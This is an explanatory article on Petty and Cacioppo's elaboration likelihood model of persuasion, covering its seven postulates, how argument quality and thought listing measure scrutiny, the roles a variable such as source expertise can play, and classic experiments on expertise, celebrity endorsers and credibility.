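# Multiple roles of a single variable in the elaboration likelihood model

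## How the elaboration likelihood model explains attitude change

The elaboration likelihood model is a theory of persuasion that the American social psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo developed in the late 1970s and early 1980s. According to the model, how people change their minds after reading or hearing a message depends on how much they think about its content. People who think hard are swayed mostly by the merits of the arguments, while those who think little rely on something simpler, such as the speaker's reputation. The same variable can also change attitudes by different processes under different conditions. A variable is any feature of the source, the message, the recipient or the setting that can differ from one occasion to the next, and the usual example is a speaker's expertise.

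In *The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion* (1986), Petty and Cacioppo recall that psychologists still disagreed, after decades of experiments, about how the most ordinary variables affect persuasion. Common sense since Aristotle has held, for example, that expert speakers are more persuasive, and Kelman and Hovland found this in 1953. But Rhine and Severance found no effect of expertise in 1970, and Sternthal, Dholakia and Leavitt found in 1978 that it made speakers less persuasive. Results were similarly mixed for nearly every variable studied, and nobody could say which result to expect when. In a 1977 survey of the field, the psychologist Muzafer Sherif described a "reigning confusion in the area".

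Earlier theories each explained part of attitude change. According to Petty and Briñol's (2008) history in *Psychological Processes Underlying Persuasion*, the first researchers assumed that a message persuades people once they have attended to it, understood it and remembered it. But people could learn a message without changing their attitudes, and change their attitudes without learning the message. Cognitive response theory, which dates from 1968, therefore proposed that a message succeeds if the thoughts it prompts in the recipient are mostly favourable. This explained persuasion in attentive audiences, but not how experimenters had also changed the attitudes of inattentive ones. Petty and Cacioppo kept the emphasis on people's own thoughts and added an account of what happens when people have few such thoughts.

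### Elaboration and the two routes

An attitude is someone's overall evaluation of a person, object, issue or proposal, from unfavourable to favourable. In their handbook chapter *Attitudes*, Tormala and Rucker (2025) still treat an attitude as a general evaluation that may draw on beliefs, feelings and memories of one's own behaviour.

Elaboration means thinking about the information that bears on the merits of what one is judging, and relating it to what one already knows. A reader who can repeat every sentence of a text has not elaborated on it unless they have added something, such as an objection or an implication of their own. Elaboration likelihood is how probable such thinking is, and it depends on motivation and ability. A topic with consequences for the reader raises motivation. Background knowledge, clear writing and repetition raise ability, while a noisy room lowers it. Because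 elaboration requires both, someone who badly wants to evaluate a technical proposal but cannot follow it will have to rely on other information, perhaps the author's credentials.

Elaboration runs along a continuum, from no thought about the arguments to a full examination of each one. The two "routes" refer to attitude change towards the ends of this continuum. Attitude change on the central route rests mostly on elaboration, while on the peripheral route it rests mostly on processes that need little elaboration, such as forming a pleasant association or applying a rule of thumb.

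Petty and Cacioppo compare the central and peripheral routes to two students taking a multiple-choice exam. One has studied, relates each question to what they know of the subject, and picks the answer that seems right. The other has not studied, and reasons that "a" is seldom correct or that "c" has already come up twice. The first student may still get the answer wrong, because elaboration is an attempt at a sound judgement and does not guarantee one. The second student's guessing strategies can also take real effort. Similarly, a listener may reason at some length that a politician who argues against their own interests must be honest, and accept the proposal for that reason. Petty and Cacioppo still place this on the peripheral route, because the listener has thought about the speaker and not about the proposal.

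Petty and Cacioppo classify the processes by which attitudes change, rather than sorting variables into arguments (such as facts and figures) and cues (such as expertise, good looks and music). The same variable can therefore enter into different processes. They illustrate this with an imaginary cigarette advertisement that shows riders in majestic mountain country above a list of twenty reasons to buy the brand. For teenage smokers who care mainly about image, the scenery is information about what they want from a cigarette, and they may think about it carefully. For non-smokers over fifty, who have no stake in the matter, the same scenery can produce a passing liking for the brand. People can also process the twenty reasons differently. Older smokers worried about their health may examine them one by one, while teenage non-smokers may simply notice that there are a lot of them. Petty and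 Briñol report experimental support for this last contrast: adding weak reasons to a message makes it more persuasive to people who are thinking little and less persuasive to people who are examining each reason.

### The seven postulates

By 1986 Petty and Cacioppo had condensed the model into seven postulates. In paraphrase:

1. People want to hold correct attitudes. "Correct" means correct by the person's own standards, since an evaluation cannot be right in any absolute sense.
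2. How much people elaborate, and in what way, varies with the person and the situation.
3. A variable can change attitudes in more than one way.
4. Some variables raise or lower scrutiny in a fairly even-handed manner. More scrutiny brings out both the merits of good arguments and the flaws in bad ones; less scrutiny hides both.
5. Other variables tilt the thinking, so that favourable thoughts, or unfavourable ones, come more readily.
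6. Cues and scrutiny trade off. The less people examine the arguments, the more the cues matter, and the other way round.
7. Attitude changes that come mostly from thinking about the arguments last longer, predict behaviour better and stand up better to opposing messages than changes that come mostly from cues.

The fourth and fifth postulates distinguish how hard people think from how fairly they think. A couple choosing their first mortgage want the best loan and do not mind which bank offers it, so they have reason to weigh the offers evenly. Parents wondering whether their children are delinquents may think just as hard, but they would find one of the answers threatening. A person can therefore take the central route and still be badly biased. Petty and Cacioppo concede that purely objective and purely biased thinking may both be rare.

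### How researchers measure scrutiny

Researchers cannot observe elaboration directly, so the model depends heavily on indirect measures. The most important uses two messages that argue for the same proposal, one with strong arguments and one with weak ones. Petty and Cacioppo choose the arguments by pretest. They ask people to think carefully about a message, then examine the thoughts it produces. The arguments count as strong if those thoughts are mostly favourable and weak if they are mostly unfavourable.

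Petty and Cacioppo's best-known materials concern a "senior comprehensive exam" that students would have to pass in their main subject to graduate. *A Normative and Empirical Approach to Petty and Cacioppo's 'Strong' and 'Weak' Arguments* (2002) reproduces one of the strong arguments, which cites a five-year study in which undergraduate grades at Duke University rose by 31% after it introduced the exam, against 8% at comparable universities without one. One of the weak arguments for the exam is that it would make students more anxious.

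The measure of scrutiny is then the gap between the two messages:

*argument-quality effect = average attitude after the strong message − average attitude after the weak message*

People who read a message closely respond to the difference between good and bad arguments, while people who skim miss much of that difference, so their attitudes vary little with argument quality. Suppose, with invented numbers on a nine-point scale, that readers in a quiet room average 7 after a strong message and 3 after a weak one. With a distracting task added, the averages become 6 and 4, which halves the gap from 4 to 2. Distraction makes the strong message less persuasive because it interrupts favourable thoughts, and it makes the weak message more persuasive because it interrupts unfavourable ones. Petty and Briñol attribute this pattern to an experiment by Petty, Wells and Brock in 1976. An investigator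 who had used only the strong message would have reported that distraction hurts persuasion, and one who had used only the weak message would have reported that it helps. Some of the contradictions in the older literature could well have arisen this way.

Daniel O'Keefe, a communication scholar, objected in 1990 that if strong arguments are defined as those that persuade people who think about them, then the finding that thoughtful people prefer strong arguments is true by definition. This seems right about that finding, but it is less damaging to the use of pretested messages as a measuring tool. Experiments are still needed to find out whether distraction or a speaker's expertise changes the difference in persuasion between strong and weak messages. However, the definition does allow experimenters to blame faulty messages whenever the model requires a difference and none appears.

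O'Keefe also wanted to know what makes the strong arguments strong. To address this question, two judges in the 2002 study put a standard set of critical questions to eighteen of the exam arguments. For the strong arguments, about 90% of the answers counted in the argument's favour and 3% against it; for the weak ones, 71% counted in favour and 25% against. So the pretest picks out arguments that are better by an independent standard, but readers may notice only part of the difference. Areni and Lutz (1988), in *The role of argument quality in the elaboration likelihood model*, distinguished how probable an argument makes an outcome from how desirable that outcome is. Their participants saw a difference between the strong and weak arguments in desirability but none in probability, although the 2002 analysis found flaws of both kinds. *The Importance and Use of Normative Criteria to Manipulate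 Argument Quality*, a later review of weak arguments in published experiments, found that some named consequences irrelevant to the participants and that others named undesirable consequences, which made them in effect arguments against the proposal. Readers need little care to recognise that a consequence such as more anxiety is bad. A large argument-quality effect is therefore good evidence that people took in what the message claimed, but weaker evidence that they checked its reasoning.

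Researchers usually add a second measure, thought listing. After the message, participants write down what they were thinking, and then they or independent judges mark each thought as favourable, unfavourable or neutral. The number of relevant thoughts roughly indicates how much participants elaborated. Thought favourability is the balance of favourable over unfavourable thoughts, and a common index of it subtracts the unfavourable from the favourable and divides by the total. People can list only the thoughts they remember and are willing to write down, but the lists still reflect their thinking more directly than a question such as "How carefully did you read this?" Lindenberger (2025), in a master's thesis on measures of elaboration, classes thought listings as objective measures and such self-ratings as subjective ones, and notes that researchers do not always distinguish the two.

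To study the effects of thinking, experimenters also need to make some people think more than others, and they usually do this by changing how much the topic concerns them. In the exam studies, some students learn that the exam may begin next year, in time to affect them, and others that it would begin in ten years, long after they have left. In the 2002 Dutch study, the place differed as well. The exam would begin either next year at the students' own university in Nijmegen or in about ten years at Leiden. The arguments stay the same, so any change in the argument-quality effect should come from the change in relevance. However, relevance may do more than increase scrutiny. Students who would have to sit the exam have something to lose, and Petty and Cacioppo themselves say that a stake in the answer can bias people's thinking as well as increase it.

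Another approach is to measure need for cognition, a personality trait defined as how much someone enjoys and seeks effortful thinking. People high in it tend to scrutinise messages even when little is at stake, so researchers can compare high and low scorers without altering the message or its consequences. As with any measured trait, however, participants are not assigned their scores, so high scorers may differ from low scorers in other ways, such as how much they already know.

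### Why the route matters

Two people can finish a message with the same favourable opinion, one after weighing the arguments and the other after glancing at the speaker's title. A questionnaire given immediately afterward would not show the difference. According to the model's seventh postulate, the opinion based on weighing the arguments should last longer. Petty and Cacioppo began developing the model to explain why some attitude changes last and others fade.

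Petty and Cacioppo's reasons have to do with memory. Someone who elaborates returns to what they know about the subject with each new argument, which links the ideas together and makes the resulting attitude easier to recall, defend and act on. Knowing that they have thought the matter through may also make them more confident. Someone who relies on a cue may consult their knowledge once, or never. Petty and Cacioppo restrict the prediction to people who received the same message and changed to the same degree, and they allow that a cue can produce a lasting attitude if people meet it often enough.

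*Elaboration and Validation Processes* (Briñol and Petty, 2015) describes a study in which Cárdaba, Briñol, Horcajo and Petty gave participants a compelling message in favour of a minority group and varied how able and willing participants were to think about it. Prejudice fell by the same amount whether people thought much or little, but among those who had thought more, the reduction lasted longer and held up better against a later message attacking the group. Because the initial change was equal, its size cannot explain the difference.

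A more recent review by Tormala and Rucker describes experiments in which feeling sure of an attitude helped people resist persuasion only if the attitude was clearly positive or clearly negative. When the attitude was mixed, feeling sure of it made them easier to persuade. Careful thought often turns up points on both sides, so an attitude formed that way may not resist persuasion.

The old puzzle about experts also applies to an AI system that tells people how sure it is of an answer. How certain the system says it is, or sounds, might persuade a reader who checks nothing, make no difference to one who works through the answer, and count against the system with one who finds the answer poor. If the elaboration likelihood model is right, whether confident answers persuade people depends on how much those people are thinking.

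## The four original roles and the result each one predicts

The third of the model's seven postulates is the source of the idea that a speaker's expertise, or an AI system's stated certainty, can persuade some people and leave others unmoved. In *The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion*, Petty and Cacioppo write that a variable can influence how much attitudes change, and which way, by acting as an argument, by acting as a peripheral cue, or by altering "the extent or direction of issue and argument elaboration". The postulate joins these with "and/or", so a variable may do more than one at once.

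The last clause contains two roles. A variable that changes the extent of elaboration makes people think more, or less, about the arguments. A variable that changes its direction makes favourable thoughts, or unfavourable ones, more likely. Together with the first two clauses this gives the argument role, the cue role, the amount-of-thinking role and the bias role. (The validation role, in which a variable changes how much people trust thoughts they have already had, came later.)

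On its own, the postulate would allow almost any result, because it does not specify when a variable will play which role. Petty and Briñol narrow it by tying the roles to levels of elaboration. They expect variables to act as cues when people are thinking little, and as arguments or sources of bias when people are thinking hard. Between these extremes, a variable can change how much people think about a message if nothing else has already determined this.

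### Low elaboration: the cue role

*The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion* defines a peripheral cue as anything in the situation that can change attitudes without people having to process the arguments. Some cues work through feelings that people come to associate with the proposal, which experimenters have produced with food and electric shocks. Other cues allow a quick inference. People who notice that they have already bought a product may conclude that they must like it. Similarly, people may conclude that an expert is probably right because experts tend to be right.

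Even the position a message takes can be a cue. Petty and Cacioppo imagine a taxpayer who rejects a reform plan because it would raise taxes, regardless of the reasons for the plan.

People who rely on a cue do not examine the arguments, so the cue should change their attitudes by about the same amount whether the arguments are strong or weak. Argument quality should have little effect in any group, and the group with the favourable cue should like the proposal more.

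### High elaboration: the argument and bias roles

People who are thinking hard may treat the same variable as one more piece of information about the proposal. Whether it counts as an argument depends on what they are judging. A picture of a mountain lake is an argument in an advertisement for a holiday resort, because guests pay partly for the view. In a car advertisement, the picture is almost irrelevant to the car's merits, although it may still work as a cue for someone leafing through a magazine. Good looks are irrelevant to most jobs, but an employer choosing a model to sell cosmetics could reasonably count them as a qualification. Petty and Briñol suggest that an attractive endorser can provide visual evidence that a beauty product works.

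It also depends on who is judging. *The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion* describes 1985 experiments by Mark Snyder and Kenneth DeBono on self-monitoring, a personality trait that reflects how much people care about the image they convey. In one, participants saw either three advertisements that sold an image or three that described the product. One picture showed a man and a woman smiling at each other over coffee in a candlelit room. Its image slogan promised a cosy evening, and its descriptive slogan listed the coffee's flavours. High self-monitors were willing to pay more for products with image advertisements, and low self-monitors for products with descriptive ones.

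Snyder and DeBono thought that both groups were judging the products on their merits, and Petty and Cacioppo agree. But willingness to pay does not establish this. High self-monitors who gave the coffee no thought might have been willing to pay more only because the cosy slogan gave them a pleasant feeling.

Feelings can be arguments. On a topic like a compulsory exam, Petty and Cacioppo expect most people to care mainly about facts and consequences, but they allow that feelings or past behaviour may be central for other topics. For example, someone deciding whether to ride a roller coaster again has good reason to consider how much they enjoyed it last time.

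In the argument role, readers weigh the variable alongside everything else in the message. Argument quality still has a large effect on their attitudes, and a favourable value of the variable improves attitudes by roughly the same amount for strong and weak messages. This is a simplification that assumes readers add up their reasons. If they average them instead, a good credential will help a weak message more than a strong one.

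A variable can also influence careful readers by biasing their thoughts about the arguments. Petty and Cacioppo contrast this relatively biased thinking with relatively objective thinking, in which people try to find the truth, whatever it is, and have the knowledge and opportunity to be impartial. Petty and Cacioppo compare objective thinking to bottom-up processing, in which incoming information guides the conclusion. Biased thinking is closer to top-down processing, in which existing beliefs govern how people interpret the information.

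Biased thinking can come from what people want or from what they know. Somebody who knows ten facts in favour of a policy and one against it will find supporting thoughts easier to produce, even while trying to be fair. Petty and Briñol consider a message's position one of the most powerful sources of bias, since people tend to think favourably about messages that agree with their attitudes, values or identity and unfavourably about messages that oppose them. Other variables can counteract that preference, such as reactance, the resentment people feel when someone seems to restrict their freedom to choose, which can turn their thoughts against a position they favour.

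Expertise biases thinking if readers interpret ambiguous arguments more favorably when they come from an expert. For example, an author who wants a roundabout at a busy junction might write that accidents fell by a fifth after another town built one. Some readers will take this as support, while others will wonder whether traffic fell as well. The author's reputation can influence which thought comes first. It has less influence if the author supplies ten years of accident figures for fifty junctions, or gives no reason beyond liking roundabouts. The model therefore predicts that experts will be more persuasive than novices when the arguments are ambiguous, with little or no difference when they are clearly strong or clearly weak.

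That prediction suits a mild influence such as a job title, but parents reading evidence against their own children may well find fault with strong arguments too.

This kind of bias can only occur when people are generating thoughts, so it belongs at the high end of the continuum. Telling people to think harder may therefore not make them fairer, because they may just produce more thoughts that lean the same way.

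### Moderate elaboration: the amount-of-thinking role

Scrutiny can stay low because the room is noisy or the topic is unimportant, or high because a proposal will affect the reader next year. When conditions do neither, people have to decide whether a message deserves the effort, and something about its source may determine their choice. But an expert source cannot make readers examine a message much more closely if they are already examining every sentence, and it will not make them start if they cannot follow the text.

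In this role, expertise affects attitudes only by changing how closely people scrutinize the message. More scrutiny makes strong messages more persuasive and weak ones less so, while less scrutiny does the reverse. An expert's name may suggest that a text is worth reading closely, or that nobody needs to check it. The postulate does not specify which will happen, so a researcher needs some further reason to expect one or the other.

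Moderate elaboration is also hard to identify. Elaboration has no unit of measurement, so a researcher can say that one group is probably thinking more than another but cannot easily say beforehand that either is thinking a moderate amount. If the researcher infers a moderate level from the pattern of results that the model predicts for it, those results cannot test the model. Critics have charged more broadly that no result could disprove the postulate.

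Petty and Cacioppo (1986) explain in *Intricacies of the Elaboration Likelihood Model* that they cannot give a complete list of cues, or of variables that make thinking more objective or more biased, because the same variable can belong on several lists. A variable's role can depend on its strength as well as on the level of elaboration. Repeating a message generally helps people scrutinise it, but a great deal of repetition may motivate them to reject it, which turns their thinking from relatively objective to biased. Petty and Cacioppo suggest that very high personal relevance can have the same effect. In an experiment, three hearings of a strong message might therefore be more persuasive than one, but thirty might be less persuasive than three.

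### A worked example

The figures in this example are invented. The residents of a town read a proposal to replace the traffic lights at a junction with a roundabout, then rate it from 1 (very bad) to 9 (very good). Before reading, half of them learn that the author is a traffic engineer with twenty years' experience, and the other half that the author is a school pupil. Within each half, some read strong arguments and others read weak ones. Each row gives the average ratings if the author's expertise plays only the role in that row.

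| Role of expertise | Engineer, strong arguments | Engineer, weak arguments | Pupil, strong arguments | Pupil, weak arguments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cue | 6.5 | 6.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Amount of thinking | 7 | 3 | 5.5 | 4.5 |
| Argument | 8 | 4 | 7 | 3 |
| Bias | 7 | 3 | 7 | 3 |

In the cue row, the residents respond to the job title rather than the reasons, so the engineer is two points ahead with either message and the argument-quality effect is zero for both authors.

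In the amount-of-thinking row, the argument-quality effect is 4 points for the engineer and 1 point for the pupil, so in this version expertise has increased scrutiny. Each author averages 5 across the two messages, so a researcher who looked only at the averages would conclude that expertise makes no difference. A study with a single message would also mislead, as in the distraction example, because the engineer is 1.5 points ahead with the strong message and 1.5 points behind with the weak one. A single process can therefore make expertise appear to help, hurt or have no effect, the three results that made the older research on expertise so confusing.

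For the argument row, suppose the proposal also puts the author in charge of designing the roundabout. The author's experience is then part of what the town would get, so careful readers have good reason to count it. The engineer gains one point with either message, and the argument-quality effect remains 4 points for both authors.

The bias row shows no effect of expertise because both messages are clear-cut. Expertise would make a difference only if some residents read a third message with ambiguous arguments, for which the average might be 6 with the engineer as author and 4 with the pupil. Researchers who left out such a message could miss the bias and conclude that careful readers had ignored who the author was.

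Real results are unlikely to match any one row exactly, because people in the same experimental group differ in how much they think, and averaging hides those differences. Suppose half the residents skim and respond as the cue row predicts, while the other half read closely and respond as the bias row predicts. The engineer will then average 6.75 with strong arguments and 4.75 with weak ones, against 5.75 and 3.75 for the pupil. Expertise adds one point to each message, and strong arguments add two points over weak ones. This looks like a weaker version of the argument row, even though no resident treated the engineer's experience as an argument.

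### Telling a cue from an argument

In both the cue row and the argument row, the engineer scores higher whether the arguments are strong or weak. Researchers call this overall difference a main effect. It shows that expertise helped, but not whether residents used it as a shortcut or weighed it as a reason. The argument-quality effect helps somewhat, since people who respond identically to good and bad reasons have probably not weighed much. But a moderate argument-quality effect doesn't show which way residents used expertise, as the mixed group of skimmers and close readers illustrates.

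Another test is to change whether the variable is relevant to the merits. Some residents could read that the author will design the roundabout, and others that a different firm will. If careful readers prefer the engineer's proposal only when the engineer would do the work, experience was serving as an argument. A rule such as "experts are usually right" should help the engineer in both versions. The test is imperfect for expertise, because an engineer's support may be good evidence for a roundabout no matter who builds it. Scenery allows a cleaner comparison, since a lake has little to do with the quality of a car. If a beautiful view makes careful readers favor a resort but not a car, the view was probably working as an argument.

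Thought listings provide another kind of evidence. Residents who treat expertise as an argument should list it as a reason, perhaps by writing that the engineer has done this before. If expertise biases their reading, they should list more favourable thoughts about the accident figures, and those thoughts should account statistically for their higher ratings. If expertise acts as a cue, it should raise their ratings without much changing their thoughts about the arguments. But people write these lists after reading, so someone who already likes a proposal because of the engineer's title may think up reasons when an experimenter asks for them, which would make a cue look like a bias.

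Researchers can also wait and measure attitudes again, since attitudes formed with little thought should fade sooner. If the engineer's advantage has vanished after a month, the engineer more likely acted as a cue. Persistence does not distinguish the argument role from the bias role, since both involve a good deal of thinking. Researchers who identify cues by how quickly their effects fade also cannot use that fading as evidence that the model is right about cues, because the reasoning would be circular.

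Research on message matching shows how these patterns have helped to identify a single variable's roles. A matched message appeals to what its recipient cares about, such as image for high self-monitors and quality for low ones. Petty and Briñol report that matching usually increases persuasion, apparently by different processes at different levels of thinking. When people are thinking little, simply asserting that the arguments fit their values may be enough to persuade them, an effect for which Petty and Briñol cite DeBono (1987). When people are thinking more, matching can bias their thoughts. Research by Lavine and Snyder (1996) suggested that high self-monitors are more motivated to produce favourable thoughts about image appeals than about appeals to values.

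Petty and Wegener found in 1998 that matching can also change the amount of thinking. They gave high and low self-monitors messages about a product's image or its quality, with strong or weak arguments for each. For example, a strong image message promised lasting beauty, while a weak one promised only momentary beauty. Argument strength affected attitudes more when the message matched the reader, which suggests that matching had increased scrutiny. An advertiser with only weak arguments could therefore do worse by tailoring them to the audience.

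These studies make it plausible that matching can play several roles. They provide less evidence about whether a given match changes its role as people think more, because the kind of match differed from study to study. An experiment to test this would use the same messages and vary only how much people think about them.

### The trade-off between cues and scrutiny

The third postulate is easily confused with the sixth, under which cues matter less as people scrutinise the arguments more. The sixth postulate is about a process, the use of cues, rather than about a variable such as expertise. When people stop using expertise as a cue, it can still influence them through other processes.

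In *The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion*, Petty and Cacioppo describe two responses to a tax proposal from the US Secretary of the Treasury. One person goes to the library, consults tax lawyers and works out their own taxes under it. Another accepts the proposal largely because of who is making it. The sixth postulate implies that the first person should rely less on the Secretary's standing as a shortcut. But that person may also think that the Secretary has seen better revenue forecasts than outside critics have, and count this as a reason to believe the plan would work.

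Suppose, again with invented figures, that the Secretary's name adds 1.5 points to the rating of someone who hardly thinks about the proposal, all through the cue role. For someone who studies the proposal, the name might add only 0.25 points through the cue role and 1.25 through the argument role. The total is 1.5 points in both cases, so a graph of the total against the amount of thinking would be flat, even though the cue role had lost most of its influence.

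So the model does not imply that careful people are less affected by expertise, and an equally large effect among careful and careless readers does not refute the trade-off. A fair test would need a variable that has no bearing on the merits, together with arguments so clearly strong or weak that the variable could not bias how readers judge them. For example, a car advertisement could combine pleasant scenery with such arguments. If the scenery influenced careful readers as much as careless ones, and the careful readers had not tried to correct for it, the result would be evidence against the sixth postulate.

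People who rely less on cues do not necessarily judge a message more fairly. A committed partisan who studies every line of an opponent's plan may care very little about its author's reputation and still be determined to find fault with it.

### When people correct for a bias

People sometimes suspect that something irrelevant is influencing them and try to remove its effect. In the 1990s, Duane Wegener and Petty proposed the flexible correction model to explain how they do this. In their account, to correct a bias, people must suspect it, have some idea of its direction and size, and be both willing and able to adjust for it. Their idea of its direction and size may be wrong. Thinking hard is not enough, because a reader can study a message closely without noticing that the author's charm has affected their view of it.

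An employer is comparing two applicants with equally good records, one of whom is strikingly attractive. If the job is selling cosmetics, the employer may regard looks as a qualification and see nothing to correct, but if it is bookkeeping, the employer may decide that looks have distorted the comparison and lower the attractive applicant's rating. If looks added half a point to that rating, but the employer believes they added a point and a half and subtracts that much, the attractive applicant ends up a full point behind the equally qualified rival. If looks had made no difference, the same correction would have left the applicant a point and a half behind.

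Overcorrection can also make an expert less persuasive than a novice. Suppose that careful residents in the roundabout example worry about being too impressed by the engineer and adjust too far. They might give the engineer's proposal 6 points with strong arguments and 2 with weak ones, each a point lower than the pupil's 7 and 3. If expertise had instead made residents read more closely, the engineer would score higher than the pupil with strong arguments and lower with weak ones. A researcher who tested only weak arguments could therefore not tell whether residents had read the engineer's arguments more closely or overcorrected for the engineer's reputation, because the engineer would score lower than the pupil in both cases.

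## Experiments on expertise, attractiveness and mood

To test whether a variable plays different roles, researchers have to vary how much people think as well as the variable itself. They use factorial experiments, which vary several things at once and give each combination to a separate group. A typical design crosses the relevance of the topic (high or low), the arguments (strong or weak) and the source (expert or not), which makes eight groups. The researchers can then see whether the source had more effect on people who read closely or on those who didn't.

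### Expertise and fame as cues

Shelly Chaiken ran one of the earliest experiments of this kind for a doctoral dissertation. Chaiken and Ledgerwood (2015) describe it in *A Theory of Heuristic and Systematic Information Processing*. Undergraduates read an interview with a university administrator who either praised or disparaged students, then gave two or six arguments for a change such as replacing semesters with trimesters. Chaiken (1980) found that students who expected to discuss the change later responded to the number of arguments and not to how likeable the administrator was, while those who expected to discuss something else responded to likeability instead.

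But a reader can count arguments without evaluating them. Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman (1981), in *Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion*, pointed out that "six reasons" might be as simple a cue as "a nice man". Chaiken's more involved students also remembered more of the arguments and reported more thoughts about the issue. They were probably doing more than counting, but the design could not rule out that they had only counted. Petty and colleagues therefore gave every listener eight arguments and varied only their quality.

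The participants were 145 undergraduates at the University of Missouri, who believed they were rating the broadcast quality of recorded policy statements. Each heard the same speaker propose a compulsory final-year exam. Some heard that the exam might begin the following year, and others that it might begin in ten years. Half were told that the statement came from the Carnegie Commission on Higher Education, chaired by a Princeton professor, and half that it came from a class at a local high school. One strong argument was that such exams had reversed a decline in test scores at other universities. One weak argument was that a friend of the author had taken such an exam and now had a prestigious academic job.

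The table gives average attitudes to the exam in standard scores, where 0 is the overall average and 1 is one standard deviation above it.

| When the exam would begin | Commission, strong arguments | Commission, weak arguments | School class, strong arguments | School class, weak arguments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next year | 0.64 | −0.38 | 0.61 | −0.58 |
| In ten years | 0.40 | 0.25 | −0.12 | −0.64 |

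Among students whom the exam could affect, strong arguments were more persuasive than weak ones by about 1.1 points, and the Commission was more persuasive than the school class by only 0.1. Among the other students, the effect of argument quality fell to about 0.3 and the Commission's advantage rose to 0.7. Both differences between the groups were statistically significant, although the one for expertise only just reached the usual threshold (p < 0.05).

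These results suggest that experts persuade some people more than others. They also suggest that relevance does not simply make people stubborn, since the students with the most at stake were the ones whom good arguments persuaded. Memory does not explain the results, because relevance did not affect how many arguments students could recall, and recall had almost no correlation with agreement.

Briñol and Petty's later summary, that the merits of the arguments had no effect for the distant exam, simplifies the averages. When the school class was the source, the strong message still averaged 0.52 higher than the weak one for that exam. The Commission's lead over the school class when the arguments were strong was exactly the same size, and neither difference was significant on its own. The Commission was reliably more persuasive than the school class only for the distant exam with weak arguments.

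Students with nothing at stake were more favourable to the exam when an expert commission proposed it than when a school class did, but the experiment does not establish that the Commission's name made them more favourable than they had been at the start. At the request of the journal's reviewers, Petty and colleagues later asked 18 students for their opinion of the exam without giving them a message, and these students averaged −0.18. Only two of the eight groups in the experiment were significantly more favourable than that, and both had heard strong arguments for an exam that might begin next year.

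In one check on the procedure, students rated the Commission's author 1.1 points better qualified than the school's on an 11-point scale. But they rated an author with strong arguments 2.7 points better qualified than one with weak arguments, whatever the label. Some students evidently inferred the author's expertise from the arguments. For an attentive listener, a label may lose its influence partly because the message provides better evidence of expertise.

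In 1983, Petty, Cacioppo and Schumann tried the same design with a consumer product in *Central and Peripheral Routes to Advertising Effectiveness*. They gave 160 Missouri undergraduates, 20 in each group, a booklet of twelve advertisements, including one for a fictitious disposable razor called Edge. Half the students expected to choose a razor as a free gift and read that Edge would soon be on sale in their city. The other half expected to choose a toothpaste and read that Edge was on trial only on the East Coast. The advertisement showed either two well-known athletes, from golf and tennis, or two middle-aged residents of Bakersfield, California. Students who saw the strong version read that Edge gave twice as many close shaves as its nearest competitor. Those who saw the weak version read that it floated in water "with a minimum of rust" and could "only be used once but will be memorable".

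Students rated the razor on a scale from −4 to 4.

| Free gift | Athletes, strong arguments | Athletes, weak arguments | Residents, strong arguments | Residents, weak arguments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Razor | 1.80 | −1.36 | 1.98 | −1.10 |
| Toothpaste | 1.85 | 1.21 | 0.96 | −0.12 |

The athletes added about 1.1 points among students who were getting toothpaste but nothing among those who were about to choose a razor, where the small difference went the other way. The argument-quality effect was 3.1 points in the razor group and 0.9 in the toothpaste group. The smaller effect was still statistically significant, which fits a continuum of elaboration better than a switch between two routes.

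The razor study provides stronger evidence than the exam experiment. A Princeton professor's support might be a good reason to favour an exam, but pretests had shown that most people considered an endorser's fame irrelevant to the merits of a razor. The arguments were also clearly good or clearly bad, which left little room for bias. The study therefore comes close to a fair test of the trade-off between cues and scrutiny, and its results supported that trade-off.

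The experiment lacks direct evidence of what the students were thinking. They listed their thoughts only after looking at all twelve advertisements, and produced an average of 1.18 thoughts about the razor, with no differences between the groups. Fame also had a limited effect. It improved the toothpaste group's opinion of the razor but didn't make them more likely to say they would buy it, whereas better arguments did increase the intention to buy.

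### Attractive endorsers as evidence

Petty and colleagues chose famous endorsers and a razor because an earlier advertising study had not gone as planned. In 1980, Petty and Cacioppo showed people a shampoo advertisement with strong or weak arguments and more or less attractive endorsers, and told them that the shampoo either would or would not be sold in their area. As expected, argument quality mattered more to people who would be able to buy the shampoo. The researchers had also expected the endorsers' attractiveness to matter less to these people, because they would read more carefully, but it mattered equally to both groups.

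They suggested that the endorsers' looks, especially their hair, served as evidence that the shampoo worked. If so, attractiveness would have had the same total effect on both groups, as a cue for people who were barely thinking and as an argument for people who were thinking hard.

This is now a standard illustration of the argument role, and a sensible interpretation, but the researchers arrived at it after seeing the results. Attractive endorsers could have produced the same averages by biasing what careful readers thought about the shampoo's other claims. The razor study supports the argument interpretation a little, because an irrelevant feature of the endorsers lost its effect on people who were thinking hard. But the two studies differ in both the product and the endorsers' appeal, which was beauty in the shampoo study and fame in the razor study. A cleaner test would keep the same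 endorsers and change only the product.

### Why expertise can invite scrutiny and honesty can discourage it

Martin Heesacker, Petty and Cacioppo demonstrated the amount-of-thinking role in 1983 with students who differed in field dependence, which is how much a person's perception of something depends on its surroundings. Field-dependent people have trouble, for example, picking out a simple shape hidden in a complicated drawing. For field-dependent students, a credible source made strong arguments more persuasive and weak arguments less persuasive. Field-independent students distinguished strong arguments from weak ones whether or not the source was credible.

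More scrutiny explains why credibility helped the strong message and hurt the weak one. Credibility cannot have served only as a cue, because then it would not have hurt the weak message. Overcorrection cannot explain the pattern either, because it would not have helped the strong message.

Honesty seems to have the opposite effect. In a preliminary study for *Source Attributions and Persuasion*, Priester and Petty (1995) found that honesty was the source characteristic people most associated with an accurate message. In three experiments, they then either told participants about the source's past honesty or led them to infer it from whether the source took the position they expected. When the source seemed honest, the attitudes of people low in need for cognition, who do not much enjoy effortful thinking, depended less on scrutiny of the message. People high in need for cognition scrutinised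 the message equally closely either way.

Psychologists often combine expertise (whether speakers know the truth) and trustworthiness (whether they will tell it) under the name "credibility", which makes these results look contradictory. A homeowner deciding whether to install a heat pump should pay close attention to advice from an engineer who sells them, both because the engineer knows a great deal and because the engineer has a motive to leave things out. If the same advice comes from a retired engineer known for blunt honesty, checking it may seem a waste of time. Honesty only saves this effort if the speaker also knows the subject, so the homeowner shouldn't rely on an honest neighbour who knows nothing about heat pumps.

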